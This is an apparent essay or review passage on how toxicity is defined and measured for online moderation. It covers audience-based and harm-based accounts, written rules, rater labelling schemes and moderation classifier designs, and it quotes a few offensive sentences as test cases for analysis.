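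Someone who defines toxicity by the audience's reaction can consistently say that "not toxic to these readers" describes their reaction and doesn't excuse the comment. This definition suits a personal filter, which only has to predict what one reader wants to see, but it gives a moderator no reason to remove anything for everyone. Many people already distinguish between not wanting to see a comment and wanting it removed. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, when participants did not want to see a comment themselves, they still thought it should be allowed online about 30% of the time.

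Moderators could give more weight to the people a comment targets, so that a majority of unaffected readers couldn't outvote them. Goyal and colleagues recommend consulting raters from the relevant group when a comment mentions it. But members of a group disagree with one another, as the very low agreement among community raters on reclaimed slurs showed. Someone also has to decide who the target is. A white nationalist may feel attacked by the sentence "racism is wrong", and few people would want his reaction to carry extra weight. The strength of his reaction can't be the reason for excluding him, so this approach relies on a moral judgement about whose injury counts.

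Another reply is that ratings would show who finds a text toxic, and a further judgement would decide whether their objection is reasonable. This is the most convincing reply, because it keeps all the evidence about audiences without letting prejudice settle the matter. But it abandons the claim that reactions determine toxicity, and it requires a standard of reasonableness that ratings can't supply. Asking raters to imagine other people's reactions doesn't supply one either. When Sap and colleagues asked raters how offensive each post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone, the two answers had a correlation of 0.86.

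A site could instead let an accountable body choose the jury. *Jury Learning* recommends that organisations publish their jury's composition and let people challenge it, as lawyers can challenge jury selection in American courts. People affected by a decision could then see whose views had shaped it. But an open procedure can still produce a prejudiced jury, especially if the community that runs it is prejudiced. *Jury Learning* also warns that platforms might use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions, and that the method requires sensitive information about raters, such as their sexuality. The body that picks the jury would also have more influence than the audience over what counts as toxic.

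### The five test cases and their audiences

"I am a gay man" is not toxic to most readers but may be toxic to those who dislike gay people. If toxicity depends on the audience, there are no grounds for calling their reaction a mistake. Raters in the study by Goyal and colleagues were similarly divided over a comment whose writer expressed fear for gay relatives. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did.

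Sap and colleagues showed all 641 participants the same five anti-Black posts, including "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference." Most people found such posts offensive, so their average rating from a broad audience would be offensive, though the average from people with strongly racist beliefs might not be.

"Keep the hell out" is harmless to someone who saw the question about the film and may be toxic to someone who didn't. On the audience view, the comment is toxic to the second reader, who hasn't misjudged it. Some traditional readers might object to the word "hell" whether or not they saw the question.

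A reclaimed slur is not toxic to the two friends who use it, but it may be toxic to a stranger who reads their conversation. Whether it counts as toxic depends on who the audience is, and defining toxicity by its audience leaves open whether that means only the people in the conversation or everyone who might see it.

An insult in a language its recipient can't read is not toxic to the recipient, who has no reaction to its meaning, but it may be toxic to a bystander who understands it.

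## Toxicity as harm done in a communicative event

Context can change what a comment means, and readers who agree on the meaning can still react differently. Berezin and colleagues therefore treat toxicity as a property of an event made up of a message, the person or group interpreting it, and the context in which they do so. They argue that moderation exists to reduce harm, so a toxicity score should measure harm, by which they mean the stress people suffer when they see a message as breaking a norm.

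### The Contextual Stress Framework

Berezin and colleagues call their proposal the Contextual Stress Framework. Its basic unit is an event:

e_a = (x, C, a)

The message, x, may be text, an image or a gesture. The context, C, includes the conversation, the participants' relationship and expectations, and the local norms. The "audience unit", a, is one reader, a subgroup or a whole community. A post read by a hundred people can therefore produce a hundred events with different scores.

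Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each event. The first, ν (nu), measures how strongly the reader perceives the message as violating the relevant norms. The second, σ (sigma), measures how much stress the reader suffers because of that interpretation, excluding stress from other causes, such as a bad day at work.

A function g combines the two into the event's toxicity, τ (tau):

τ(e_a) = g(ν, σ)

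Berezin and colleagues allow any g that meets two conditions. Toxicity must never fall when ν or σ rises, and it must be zero when either is zero. Swearing that breaks a rule but bothers nobody therefore scores zero. A doctor's honest diagnosis also scores zero, however much it distresses the patient, if the patient sees nothing wrong in being told. Speech can be toxic without hostile intent, as when a flirtatious joke meant as a compliment strikes the recipient as inappropriate and causes them stress.

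They suggest two possible functions of ν and σ, the product and the minimum, which can rank events differently. An event with ν = σ = 0.5 scores 0.25 by the product and 0.5 by the minimum, while one with ν = 1 and σ = 0.4 scores 0.4 by both. The second event is therefore worse than the first by the product but not by the minimum.

To score a message for a whole audience A, one can take a weighted average:

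T(x, C, A) = Σ w_a τ(e_a)

The weights w_a add up to 1. They can reflect how many people see the message or how closely it concerns them, and designers may give extra weight to vulnerable or targeted readers.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and describe a joke that hardly bothers the speaker's friends but distresses the person it is about. Here g is the product.

| Reader | ν | σ | τ = ν × σ |
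|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Targeted reader | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If nine readers in ten are friends and every reader counts equally, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1:

T = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.081

If the friends as a group and the targeted reader have equal weight, the score is more than four times as high:

T = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.365

A site that hides anything above 0.3 would keep the joke in the first case and hide it in the second, even though nobody's reaction has changed. Measuring stress cannot show which weights are right, because choosing them is a value judgement about whose experience matters and how much. Berezin and colleagues require designers to state whose interpretation a score represents, so that other people can at least see and challenge that judgement.

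Counting every reader equally can understate the harm of public abuse, because indifferent onlookers lower the average. The joke would score 0.72 in a private message to the target but about 0.011 in front of 999 other people who react as the friends do, even though public humiliation is usually worse than private humiliation. Using the worst-affected reader's score instead would avoid this, but one unusually sensitive reader could then determine the result.

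The two measurements also need to come from the same people. An existing toxicity classifier could supply ν, but it would usually predict an average reaction. With equal weights, the average ν in the example is 0.5 and the average σ is 0.45. Multiplying these averages gives 0.225 instead of 0.365, because it ignores that the reader who saw the worst violation also suffered the most stress.

### Harm that the target doesn't notice

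The philosopher Lynne Tirrell also defines toxicity by harm, but takes the comparison with poison more literally. In *On Toxic Speech*, a 2017 interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, she distinguishes acute poisons, which can kill in one dose, from chronic ones, which slowly impair a person's health. The damage depends on the dose, how it is delivered and how susceptible the person is. Health here means being able to function decently, which includes some autonomy, the ability to form relationships, a secure sense of self-worth and the capacity to hope.

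Tirrell's example of a small chronic dose is a teacher who, meaning to be kind, tells a struggling girl that "girls aren't good at math". A girl who trusts the teacher may not think the remark violates any norm. In the Contextual Stress Framework, ν is then zero, and so is the remark's toxicity. The toxicity stays at zero even if the remark upsets her, as it does for the patient upset by an honest diagnosis. For Tirrell, the remark is harmful because it can limit what the girl goes on to do, especially if other people repeat it.

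Tirrell told Bernier (2018), in *Investigator Calls For An "Epidemiology Of Toxic Speech"*, that derogatory terms can harm people "even when their feelings might not be hurt at all". Tirrell is mainly concerned with habits of speech, not single cruel remarks, partly because of earlier research on how derogatory language helped prepare ordinary Rwandans to kill their Tutsi neighbours. Tirrell (2019) applies the same idea to women's lives in *Toxic Misogyny and the Limits of Counterspeech*, arguing that contempt for women is so common that it shapes the people who grow up with it, and that they may have nothing to compare it with.

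Berezin and colleagues could answer part of this objection. They count earlier remarks as context, so the fiftieth remark about girls and maths could score much higher than the first. They also allow for physiological measures of stress, which might detect a reaction that the girl doesn't notice. And they could add her parents to the audience. The objection still holds if everyone involved believes the remark, since ν is then zero for all of them.

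Tirrell's account covers more kinds of harm but is difficult to turn into a score. Tirrell suggests, for example, studying whether Muslim children miss more school, and Muslim adults lose more jobs, where derogatory talk about Muslims is common. Such a study could reveal damage that no single comment causes. But discrimination can produce the same outcomes even without such talk, and a moderator couldn't use the study to decide which comments to remove.

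The account also needs a standard of health. Tirrell accepts that a neo-Nazi may find liberal speech toxic, because health depends partly on what one thinks a good life is. Tirrell replies that toxicity is a normative notion "through and through", which means that evidence of damage can't settle such disputes alone. Mari Mikkola raises a different objection in *Toxic Speech* (Tirrell and Mikkola, 2021). Misleading claims can erode democracy without attacking anyone, and Mikkola argues that they are part of how people ordinarily think and talk, and so are unlike a poison or virus from outside.

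### Harm done in the act of speaking

Other philosophers locate the harm in what a speaker does by speaking. They build on J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I hereby give you my gold pen" is making a gift, not describing one. Rae Langton's *Speech acts and unspeakable acts* (1993) uses this idea to defend the claim that pornography subordinates women, rather than just causing other people to do so.

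Langton's clearest example is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who declares that Black people may no longer vote. The declaration ranks them as inferior, makes discrimination against them legitimate and takes away one of their powers. A Black citizen who hasn't heard about the declaration and never planned to vote feels no stress from it, but has still lost the right.

Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, extends the argument with a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Some rules impose duties, and others give people powers, such as the power to make a will. Before Britain introduced same-sex marriage in 2013–14, a wedding between two men would have been legally void, however anyone felt about it. Langton suspects that social rules work similarly, so that hate speech can make it acceptable to mistreat a group or can stop its members'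 words from having their proper effect. Langton concedes that an account of the rules that empower ordinary conversation is still missing.

Unlike a legislator, an anonymous commenter has no official authority. The Philosophers' Magazine reports Langton's example of *Der Stürmer*, an anti-Semitic newspaper in Nazi Germany, whose apparent government backing gave its rankings extra force. In *Solving the Authority Problem*, Cousens (2023) uses the term "Authority Problem" for the question of how an ordinary speaker could acquire such force.

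The philosopher Ishani Maitra argues that people can gain authority when others let them take it. If one of several friends starts assigning jobs for a hike and nobody objects, the other friends are expected to do the jobs they were given. Similarly, a man who shouts at an Arab woman on a train that she doesn't belong there may gain the authority to rank her as inferior if the other passengers stay silent.

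Silence is weak evidence of permission, though, because the passengers may be afraid. They might also stay silent while someone rants at a banker, but that would hardly lower bankers' social standing, so existing inequality must explain part of the harm. If Maitra is right even about some cases, a website that knowingly leaves racist abuse in place could help give it authority. Removing the abuse would then have a benefit even if its targets never saw it, and a score based on readers' stress would not measure that benefit.

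### Problems with measuring stress

Berezin and colleagues accept that an insult nobody can read scores zero, but add that a low score doesn't make the message morally defensible. The zero means only that no harm occurred. That is reasonable to record, but a moderator who wants to stop people from trying to cause harm also needs to know what the sender intended.

A more serious problem arises with people who have become used to abuse. If the targeted reader in the worked example stops reacting, so that σ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the toxicity of the joke for that reader falls from 0.72 to 0.18. Giving the target more weight can't make up for this, because the group's score is only 0.18 even with all the weight on that reader. A long campaign of abuse could therefore lower the score of each further insult. Tirrell treats this adaptation as part of the damage, since a person who has learned to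 live with contempt may also have come to expect less.

How often targets harden in this way is an empirical question. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, people who had been targets of toxic content were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. This shows that they still recognised abuse, but not how much stress it caused them. Physiological measures might detect stress in people who say they no longer care. If they detected none, the low score would be correct by the framework's definition but would poorly reflect how badly someone had been treated.

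An easily offended audience raises the score instead. Suppose every reader of a hostile forum reacts to "I am a gay man" with ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.6. The sentence then scores 0.54 whatever the weights, well above the 0.365 for the joke. Readers could also exaggerate their distress to get an opponent's posts removed. One of the contrastive tests that Berezin and colleagues propose would check whether a system can distinguish stress from mass disapproval or coordinated reporting.

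They also say that ν measures perceived violations, not "metaphysical moral truth", and that designers must declare which norms apply. But they allow designers to base ν on a platform's rules or rater instructions, which may conflict with what readers perceive. The sentence about being gay is toxic if ν comes from the readers of the hostile forum, but if ν comes from a rule that lets people state their sexuality, both ν and the score are zero, however upset the readers are. Using the rule gives a better verdict, but only because the rule has replaced the readers' perceptions.

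Stress is also hard to observe. Cortisol is a fairly direct sign of it, but measuring it requires a sample from the body. Heart rate is easier to record, and some smartwatches can do it. Most websites would have to rely on behaviour, such as angry replies or people leaving the conversation. An angry reply may be a response to the subject, an earlier comment or something that happened offline. Someone who reads an insult and closes the page without replying leaves almost no evidence. A site that checks comments before publication has no reactions to observe, so it would have to predict them.

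Berezin and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They present the framework as a definition of what to measure and leave the choice of instrument to others. They say missing evidence should count as uncertainty, not as a sign that nobody suffered. They also warn that the framework could be used as an excuse for surveillance, and want designers to collect as little personal data as possible. These precautions are sensible, but they make the score harder to obtain. A site that collects little personal data will usually know little about its users' stress, and will have to report a wide range of uncertainty for most comments.

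### Measurement and enforcement

Berezin and colleagues separate measuring toxicity from deciding what to do with a message. A support group for bereaved parents might hide a comment that a political forum would leave up with a warning, even if both estimated the same amount of harm. The decision should also depend on the site's policy, the law, the rights of the people affected, and whether they can appeal. Tirrell similarly argues that speech can be toxic without warranting a ban, and that new social norms will often be a better remedy than law.

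This answers the complaint that the framework would force moderators to make bad decisions. A site can remove an insult that its recipient couldn't read, and it can protect "I am a gay man" on a forum full of people who hate the sentence. But in both cases the moderator reaches the right decision by ignoring the score and following a rule. The score is more useful when people agree about the norms and need to know how much harm a message has done.

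The method also doesn't fully separate measurement from moral decisions, because Berezin and colleagues let designers give vulnerable readers more weight in the score. Two sites that observed identical reactions to the joke could choose different weights and report scores of 0.081 and 0.365, before either decided anything about enforcement. Publishing the unweighted score for each group of readers would better separate the measurement from the moral decision.

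Separating measurement from enforcement does not answer the objections about the hardened target and the girl who believes her teacher, which concern whether the score measures harm at all. The score is better understood as an estimate of one kind of harm, the stress that people suffer when they recognise a violation, than as an estimate of "situated communicative harm", as Berezin and colleagues describe it.

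### The five test cases as events

The sentence "I am a gay man" scores close to zero among friendly readers but may score high among hostile ones unless the designers have declared a norm that protects it. Tirrell and Langton would not have to call it harmful merely because it upsets prejudiced people, since it doesn't rank anyone as inferior or prevent anyone from functioning decently.

The comment "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" is likely to be highly toxic for a black doctor who reads it, but not toxic at all for readers who share the preference. On Langton's account, the comment could subordinate black doctors even if none of them saw it, provided the speaker had enough authority. A hospital manager who assigned patients on this basis would have that authority, but a stranger in a comment section might not.

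"Keep the hell out" has a toxicity score of zero for a reader who saw the question about the film. If another reader missed the question and feels real stress, that event is toxic even though the stress comes from a misunderstanding. The framework doesn't imply that the writer is to blame.

When friends use a reclaimed slur with each other, the designers have to state whether strangers who read the exchange count as part of the audience and, if so, how much weight to give them.

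If toxicity is harm done in a communicative event, an insult in a language its recipient can't read has zero toxicity until someone translates it. On many speech-act accounts, it would also fail as an insult until then, because an insult succeeds only if the hearer recognises it as one.

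## Toxicity as a breach of written rules, and how labels are collected

A moderator who removes an insult its recipient couldn't read is enforcing a rule, whether or not the insult hurt anyone. For moderation, one could define a text as toxic when it breaks a published rule. The toxicity of a text x in a context C is then y = f(x, C, R), where R is the site's set of rules. The rules determine which facts about the context matter. Under a ban on insulting other users, a moderator needs to know whom "you" refers to, but not how that person felt.

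According to Röttger and colleagues, social media companies already moderate content under specific and extensive policies. To train a classifier to apply a policy, a company needs many texts that raters have labelled under that policy. The raters' instructions and the kinds of answer they can give affect what the classifier learns to measure.

### Advantages of written rules

Written rules help moderators with different tastes reach the same verdict on the same comment. Publishing the rules also lets users know before posting what is prohibited. Written rules make appeals easier too, because a user can argue that a ban on threats doesn't cover a figure of speech. It is harder to dispute an estimate that 82% of readers would object to the comment.

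However, a rule gives users no notice if they can't see it. As Röttger and colleagues mention, it took a whistleblower in 2021 to share 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators had been using. An appeal is also of little use if the site doesn't tell the user which rule the comment broke.

### Who writes the rules

The main objection to this view is that rules only move the dispute about toxicity to the people who write them. Röttger and colleagues accept that writing guidelines means choosing one belief to apply, and that this choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. A rule against criticising the government could be a bad rule even if it were clear, public and open to appeal.

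Written rules let people argue once, in public, about whether to ban mocking someone's accent, instead of arguing about each comment. That is a reason to make decisions by rules, but it doesn't justify defining toxicity as a breach of them. Suppose a site drops its ban on racist insults. If toxicity is a breach of the site's rules, the same insults stop being toxic. Users who protest that the insults are still toxic must mean something else by the word. The definition also can't classify a cruel private letter, which breaks no site's rules.

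Rules also leave gaps, especially when they depend on intent. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) examined how platform policies and labelling schemes use intent, and argue that short texts rarely reveal it. In their example, the classifier ToxicBERT flags an exasperated threat to kill someone over the dishes as toxic. Most people would recognise the exaggeration, but they would often have to guess about a less obvious joke. A ban on any statement about killing the reader would be easier to apply consistently, but it would also ban the remark about the dishes.

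### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive labelling, raters report what they personally find hateful or toxic, so the result is a survey of their beliefs. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a single belief, set out in written guidelines, even if they don't share it.

Under descriptive labelling, two people may disagree because they hold different opinions or because one of them misread the text. Low agreement then shows that the question is subjective, not that the labels are bad. Under prescriptive labelling, disagreement is a sign that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, so the organisers can correct the label or rewrite the guideline and try again.

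Many datasets are neither clearly descriptive nor clearly prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues placed 11 sources of English labels on a range between the two. Kumar and colleagues' ratings are close to the descriptive end, and the Contextual Abuse Dataset is close to the prescriptive end. The Davidson dataset fits neither category clearly, because its raters received a brief definition that depended partly on what they thought the tweet's author intended. When a tweet in such a dataset is labeled hateful, users can't tell whether the label reflects the definition or the raters' own views.

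### An experiment with three sets of instructions

To show how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues chose 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset on which the original raters had split two to one, half of them labelled hateful. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20, and every worker labelled all 200 tweets.

The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. The table shows how often raters in the same group agreed.

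| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among raters, but the short definition didn't increase it at all. Raters given the short definition disagreed about mostly the same tweets as raters who were asked for their opinions, which suggests that those given the definition still relied on their own views.

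The figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67% in the opinion group and 71% in the guidelines group. The two groups therefore used the labels in similar proportions, so the guidelines did not increase agreement simply by leading everyone to give nearly every tweet the same label.

The effect would probably be smaller for ordinary comments, since most are easier to judge than tweets that earlier raters had disagreed on. The tweets in the Davidson dataset were also found by searching for hate-related terms, so a single guideline about slurs might have settled many of the 200 cases.

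### Consistency and correctness

A kappa of 0.78 shows that the raters were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. Careful raters would have agreed almost perfectly even if the guidelines had told them to call a tweet hateful whenever it contained an even number of words. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) also note in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that raters can agree reliably on a biased judgement.

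Röttger and colleagues conclude that detailed guidelines can get raters to apply a specified belief. Agreement between raters is only indirect evidence of this, because they could all have misunderstood a guideline in the same way. A better test would compare their labels with those of the people who wrote the guidelines. Even if raters followed the guidelines perfectly, the guidelines might still describe hate speech poorly.

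*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) presents a prescriptive scheme for labelling offensive language, partly to stop raters from penalising casual and non-mainstream speech. A rule can protect such speech from raters who dislike it. Hou found that people and language models agreed more under this scheme than in the original datasets, which used descriptive instructions. But people and models can share a misunderstanding of a dialect, so their agreement doesn't show that the scheme removed the bias.

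Researchers also disagree about whether guidelines make the choice of raters less important. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that people without special experience can label the data if the guidelines are precise enough. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even then, because guidelines always have gaps and raters fill them with their own judgement. A diverse group is safer, because instructions that named a tweet's dialect reduced raters' bias against African American English but did not reliably eliminate it.

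### "And" or "or" in Jigsaw's definition

Small changes of wording can change what a toxicity label measures. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its raters needed to find only one of the two, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. The raters' instructions joined the conditions with the words "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", which also weaken "likely" to "somewhat likely".

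Suppose that among 1,000 comments, 60 are rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, 20 are polite but likely to drive people away, and 20 are both rude and likely to drive people away. The public definition would count 20 comments as toxic, while the instructions would count 100. A classifier that learned the raters' labels perfectly would have a precision of 20% when tested against the public definition.

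Jigsaw also used the stricter definition, which includes "that is likely to make people leave", in Goyal and colleagues' study comparing African American, LGBTQ and control raters. Labels from two Jigsaw projects can therefore have the same name but follow different definitions.

The difference between the two definitions may have affected the labels less than the example suggests. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who received a short definition still seemed to follow their own opinions. If Jigsaw's raters did the same, their labels don't closely follow either definition, and reading the instructions isn't enough to work out what the scores measure.

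### Yes/no labels and severity scales

In the simplest scheme, raters answer yes or no. Jigsaw's Wikipedia data use this scheme, with ten answers per comment from about 4,000 people, who each gave an average of 250. Such labels are quick to collect, but they don't show how bad a comment is, how sure each rater was, or which part of a definition the raters disagreed about.

A severity scale also records how toxic a rater finds a comment. Goyal and colleagues used −2 for "very toxic", −1 for "toxic", 0 for "unsure" and 1 for "not toxic". Averaging these scores can be misleading, because being unsure is not a degree of toxicity. If one rater answers "very toxic" and two answer "not toxic", the average is 0, the same as if all three were unsure. If two raters answer "very toxic" and three answer "not toxic", the average is −0.2. Goyal and colleagues counted averages below zero as toxic, so they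 would label this comment toxic even though most raters found it non-toxic.

Raters also use scales differently, and some avoid the ends. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ruddit* that a rater who has just read several extremely offensive comments may no longer notice a moderately offensive one.

### Best–worst comparison

Hada and colleagues avoided both problems by asking for comparisons instead of ratings. They showed people four Reddit comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least. The two answers give the order of five of the six pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, A is worse than B, C and D, and B and C are worse than D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

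Each of the 6,000 comments appeared in eight different sets of four, and six raters judged each set, which gave 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of times raters chose it as most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as least offensive. If raters choose a comment as most offensive 30 times out of 48 and as least offensive 6 times, its score is (30 − 6) / 48, or 0.5. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

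Kappa is a poor test of these answers because raters will disagree about which of two almost equally offensive comments is worse, and that disagreement correctly gives the comments similar scores. Hada and colleagues instead randomly split the answers for each set into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and measured how closely the scores matched. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was 0.88, so another group of similar raters would probably produce much the same ranking.

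A ranking still doesn't show where offensiveness begins. Raters have to pick the most and least offensive of four comments, even when all four are harmless or all four are vicious. A comment's score therefore depends partly on the comments it is compared with, and Hada and colleagues deliberately included extra comments with negative or agitated language. A site using the scores would have to choose a threshold. The method also takes more work, because people read each comment 48 times, compared with ten times in the Wikipedia data.

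### Marked words, targets and guidelines

Other schemes record reasons for a label. For the TRuST dataset, Atil and colleagues had raters label 11,498 texts as toxic or not, name the social group each text concerned, and mark the words that made a text toxic. The raters were six students, paid $10 an hour, who went through three rounds of training. Only three were still available for the word marking. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for toxicity, 0.66 for the social group and 0.55 for the marked words.

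Marked words can help a moderator find an insult in a long comment, or help a developer check whether a classifier is reacting to the insult or to the name of a group. Labels for the targeted group also help with this second check. In TRuST, 75% of the texts about Black people were toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans, so a classifier could learn to treat the first group's name as a sign of toxicity. But in a third of the cases with marked words, raters marked the whole sentence, which is often the only possible answer for implicit hate.

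Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that raters record which guideline applies to a text, without seeing the final labels. The researchers then convert the guidelines into labels. If a site stops banning mild insults, for example, it can change the label attached to that guideline and keep the raters' work. With ordinary labels, it would have to pay people to read the texts again, because "toxic" doesn't show which rule a text broke. A moderator could also use the recorded guideline to explain a removal.

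They tested the method on a different task, deciding whether news sentences were subjective. Two raters used ordinary labels and two chose among 12 guidelines. The first pair needed about 60 minutes for 100 sentences, and the second pair needed about 150 minutes. When the researchers converted the guidelines into labels, the second pair agreed somewhat less than the first. Their alpha was 0.46 and 0.58 on two batches, compared with 0.54 and 0.62 for the first pair. The second pair agreed much less about which guideline applied, with an alpha of 0.29 on one batch and 0.39 on the other.

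Each method had only two raters, so small differences mean little. But raters evidently can agree on a label for different reasons, and ordinary labels don't show this. The two raters who used ordinary labels also reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on, and checking the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. High agreement on labels is therefore weak evidence that raters are following the rules.

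### Rasch scaling

Kennedy and colleagues combined raters' answers to ten questions about each comment into a score on a single scale of hatefulness. The questions included whether the comment was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, and whether it called for violence or genocide. The researchers calculated the score with Rasch scaling, a statistical method common in educational testing. An exam mark depends on the candidate's ability, the difficulty of the question and the strictness of the marker. Here, the comment takes the candidate's place, and the method estimates its hatefulness instead of ability.

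Suppose a rater is choosing between two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Let p(k) be the probability of the higher answer and p(k−1) the probability of the lower one. The model is:

log [p(k) / p(k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τ

The left side is the log-odds of the higher answer, which means the natural logarithm of how many times as likely it is as the lower one. The terms on the right are:

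| Term | Meaning | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Hatefulness of the comment | Higher ratings |
| δ (delta) | Difficulty of the question | Lower ratings |
| α (alpha) | Severity of the rater | Lower ratings |
| τ (tau) | Threshold for the step from one answer to the next | Fewer raters take that step |

The question about genocide has a high difficulty because only extreme comments get high ratings on it. The term "severity" is confusing here because a more severe rater is less likely to give high ratings (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). Such a rater would be a strict marker in an exam, but in a study of hate speech they are someone who tolerates more.

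For example, suppose a comment has θ = 2, a question has δ = 0.5 and a step has τ = 0.5. For a rater with α = 0, the right side is 1, so "strongly agree" is about 2.7 times as likely as "agree". For a more tolerant rater with α = 1, the right side is 0, and the two answers are equally likely. A high rating from the more tolerant rater is therefore stronger evidence that the comment is hateful. The model estimates these values by finding the ones that best fit all the ratings.

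The estimates are only possible if the raters' work overlaps. Otherwise, there would be no way to tell whether someone who gave low ratings was tolerant or had received mild comments. Each person therefore rated 20 new comments, covering a range of expected hatefulness, and six from a shared reference set. Four people rated each new comment. In total, 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments. At $7 per person, their pay would have come to about $78,000, or $1.56 per comment.

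The scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. They also gave the researchers reason to revise their theory. An early version of the scale placed counterspeech farthest from hate, beyond messages of support. But the example of counterspeech scored −0.82, while a supportive comment by a bisexual user scored −2.99, which is farther from hate. A later version swapped the two categories. One example of each is weak evidence, but yes/no labels could not have shown this difference at all.

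Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive method requires raters to agree, whereas Rasch scaling only requires each rater to be consistent. Kennedy and colleagues, who use Rasch scaling, expect a tolerant rater and a sensitive one to give different answers. The scaling can correct for differences between raters, but not for a prejudice that they all share.

It also assumes that a single number describes each person's tolerance. Sachdeva and colleagues analysed the same data and found that raters were typically more sensitive to comments about their own groups. They added a term to the model that depends on both the rater's identity and the target's. The extended model describes the ratings better, but it doesn't show whether a score should reflect the view of the targeted group or an average of everyone's.

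### Choosing a scheme

Bhandari recommends prescriptive labels for building a moderation system and descriptive labels for studying differences of opinion. For example, a site that wanted to remove only explicit hate couldn't safely train a classifier on people's general opinions, because many people would mark implicit hate too. The kind of answer raters give also has to suit how the labels will be used.

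| Scheme | What it adds | Cost or drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | How many people object | Ten readings per comment in the Wikipedia data; no severity | Large surveys, or simple rules |
| Severity scale | How strongly people object | Raters use scales differently | Personal filters with adjustable strictness |
| Best–worst comparison | A fine-grained ranking | 48 readings per comment in Ruddit; no natural threshold | Deciding which comments moderators read first |
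| Marked words and targets | Where the offence lies and whom it concerns | Trained raters; uninformative for much implicit hate | Explaining and checking a classifier |
| Labels tied to a guideline | Which rule applies | Two and a half times as long in the test by Ruggeri and colleagues | Enforcing rules and handling appeals |
| Rasch scaling | Severity adjusted for the rater | Ten questions per comment; overlapping raters | Comparing hatefulness across large collections |

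For a site that removes comments, recording the guideline is probably worth the extra effort, at least for a sample of difficult cases, because it reveals unclear rules before the site trains a classifier on them. Best–worst comparison and Rasch scaling are better at separating mild from severe abuse, but neither shows whether a comment is allowed. The site can also put the same written rules directly into a prompt for a language model without collecting a large set of labels, though it still needs carefully labelled cases to test the results.

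### The five test cases under written rules

Judging whether a text is toxic requires a particular set of rules. In the umbrella definition behind TRuST, for example, Atil and colleagues count negative stereotypes and discrimination based on race or sexual orientation as hate speech, and profanity, disrespectful terms and threats as abusive language.

"I am a gay man" breaks none of these rules, so by this definition it is not toxic, even on a forum where every reader objects to it. If a site banned any mention of sexuality, the same sentence would be toxic there. A critic could call that rule unjust, but the toxic label would still be correct under it.

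"I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" is toxic under this definition because it expresses a negative attitude towards people based on their race. A policy that banned only slurs and threats would allow it.

Read literally, a rule against profanity bans "Keep the hell out" both as a film title and as an angry order, because "hell" is a mild swear word. Atil and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they reject the idea that every swear word makes a text toxic. A better rule would ban swearing at someone and require moderators to check the earlier comment.

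A reclaimed slur used between friends is toxic under a rule that bans all slurs, but not under one that exempts friendly use within a group. The second rule is fairer to the friends, but a moderator who doesn't know who they are may be unable to apply it.

Sending someone an insult in a language they can't read breaks a ban on insults, but it probably wouldn't break a rule that banned only messages likely to distress their recipient.

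## How classifier designs compare

A moderation system can store its definition of toxicity in a trained classifier, a guard model, a written prompt or a collection of past decisions. The work needed to change the definition depends on where it is stored, for example when a site that bans all slurs decides to exempt reclaimed ones.

### Where each design keeps its definition

A fixed-category classifier, such as Perspective, gets its definition of toxicity from its training labels. To add an exemption, its owners have to collect new labels and retrain the model, rather than just write the exemption down. Changing the threshold is easy, but it only makes the classifier stricter or more lenient under the same definition. In this design, toxicity is usually a property of the text, as judged by the people who labelled the training data.

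*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent guard model from NVIDIA. Nemotron reads the user's prompt, any attached image and the answer together, and labels the prompt and the answer safe or unsafe. Its 24 default categories include hate, harassment, threats and profanity, but also malware, fraud and unauthorised advice, so content labelled unsafe is not necessarily toxic. Guard models apply written rules, but the developer chose the default rules and trained the model on them.

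A policy prompt gives a general-purpose language model the site's written rules and the post. The site can exempt reclaimed slurs by adding a sentence to the rules. It can also include earlier comments from the thread in the prompt so that the model can consider context.

A classifier based on past decisions compares each new post with posts that moderators have already labelled. It needs no written definition of toxicity, because a post counts as toxic if it resembles those labelled toxic. The site changes what counts as toxic by relabelling old posts.

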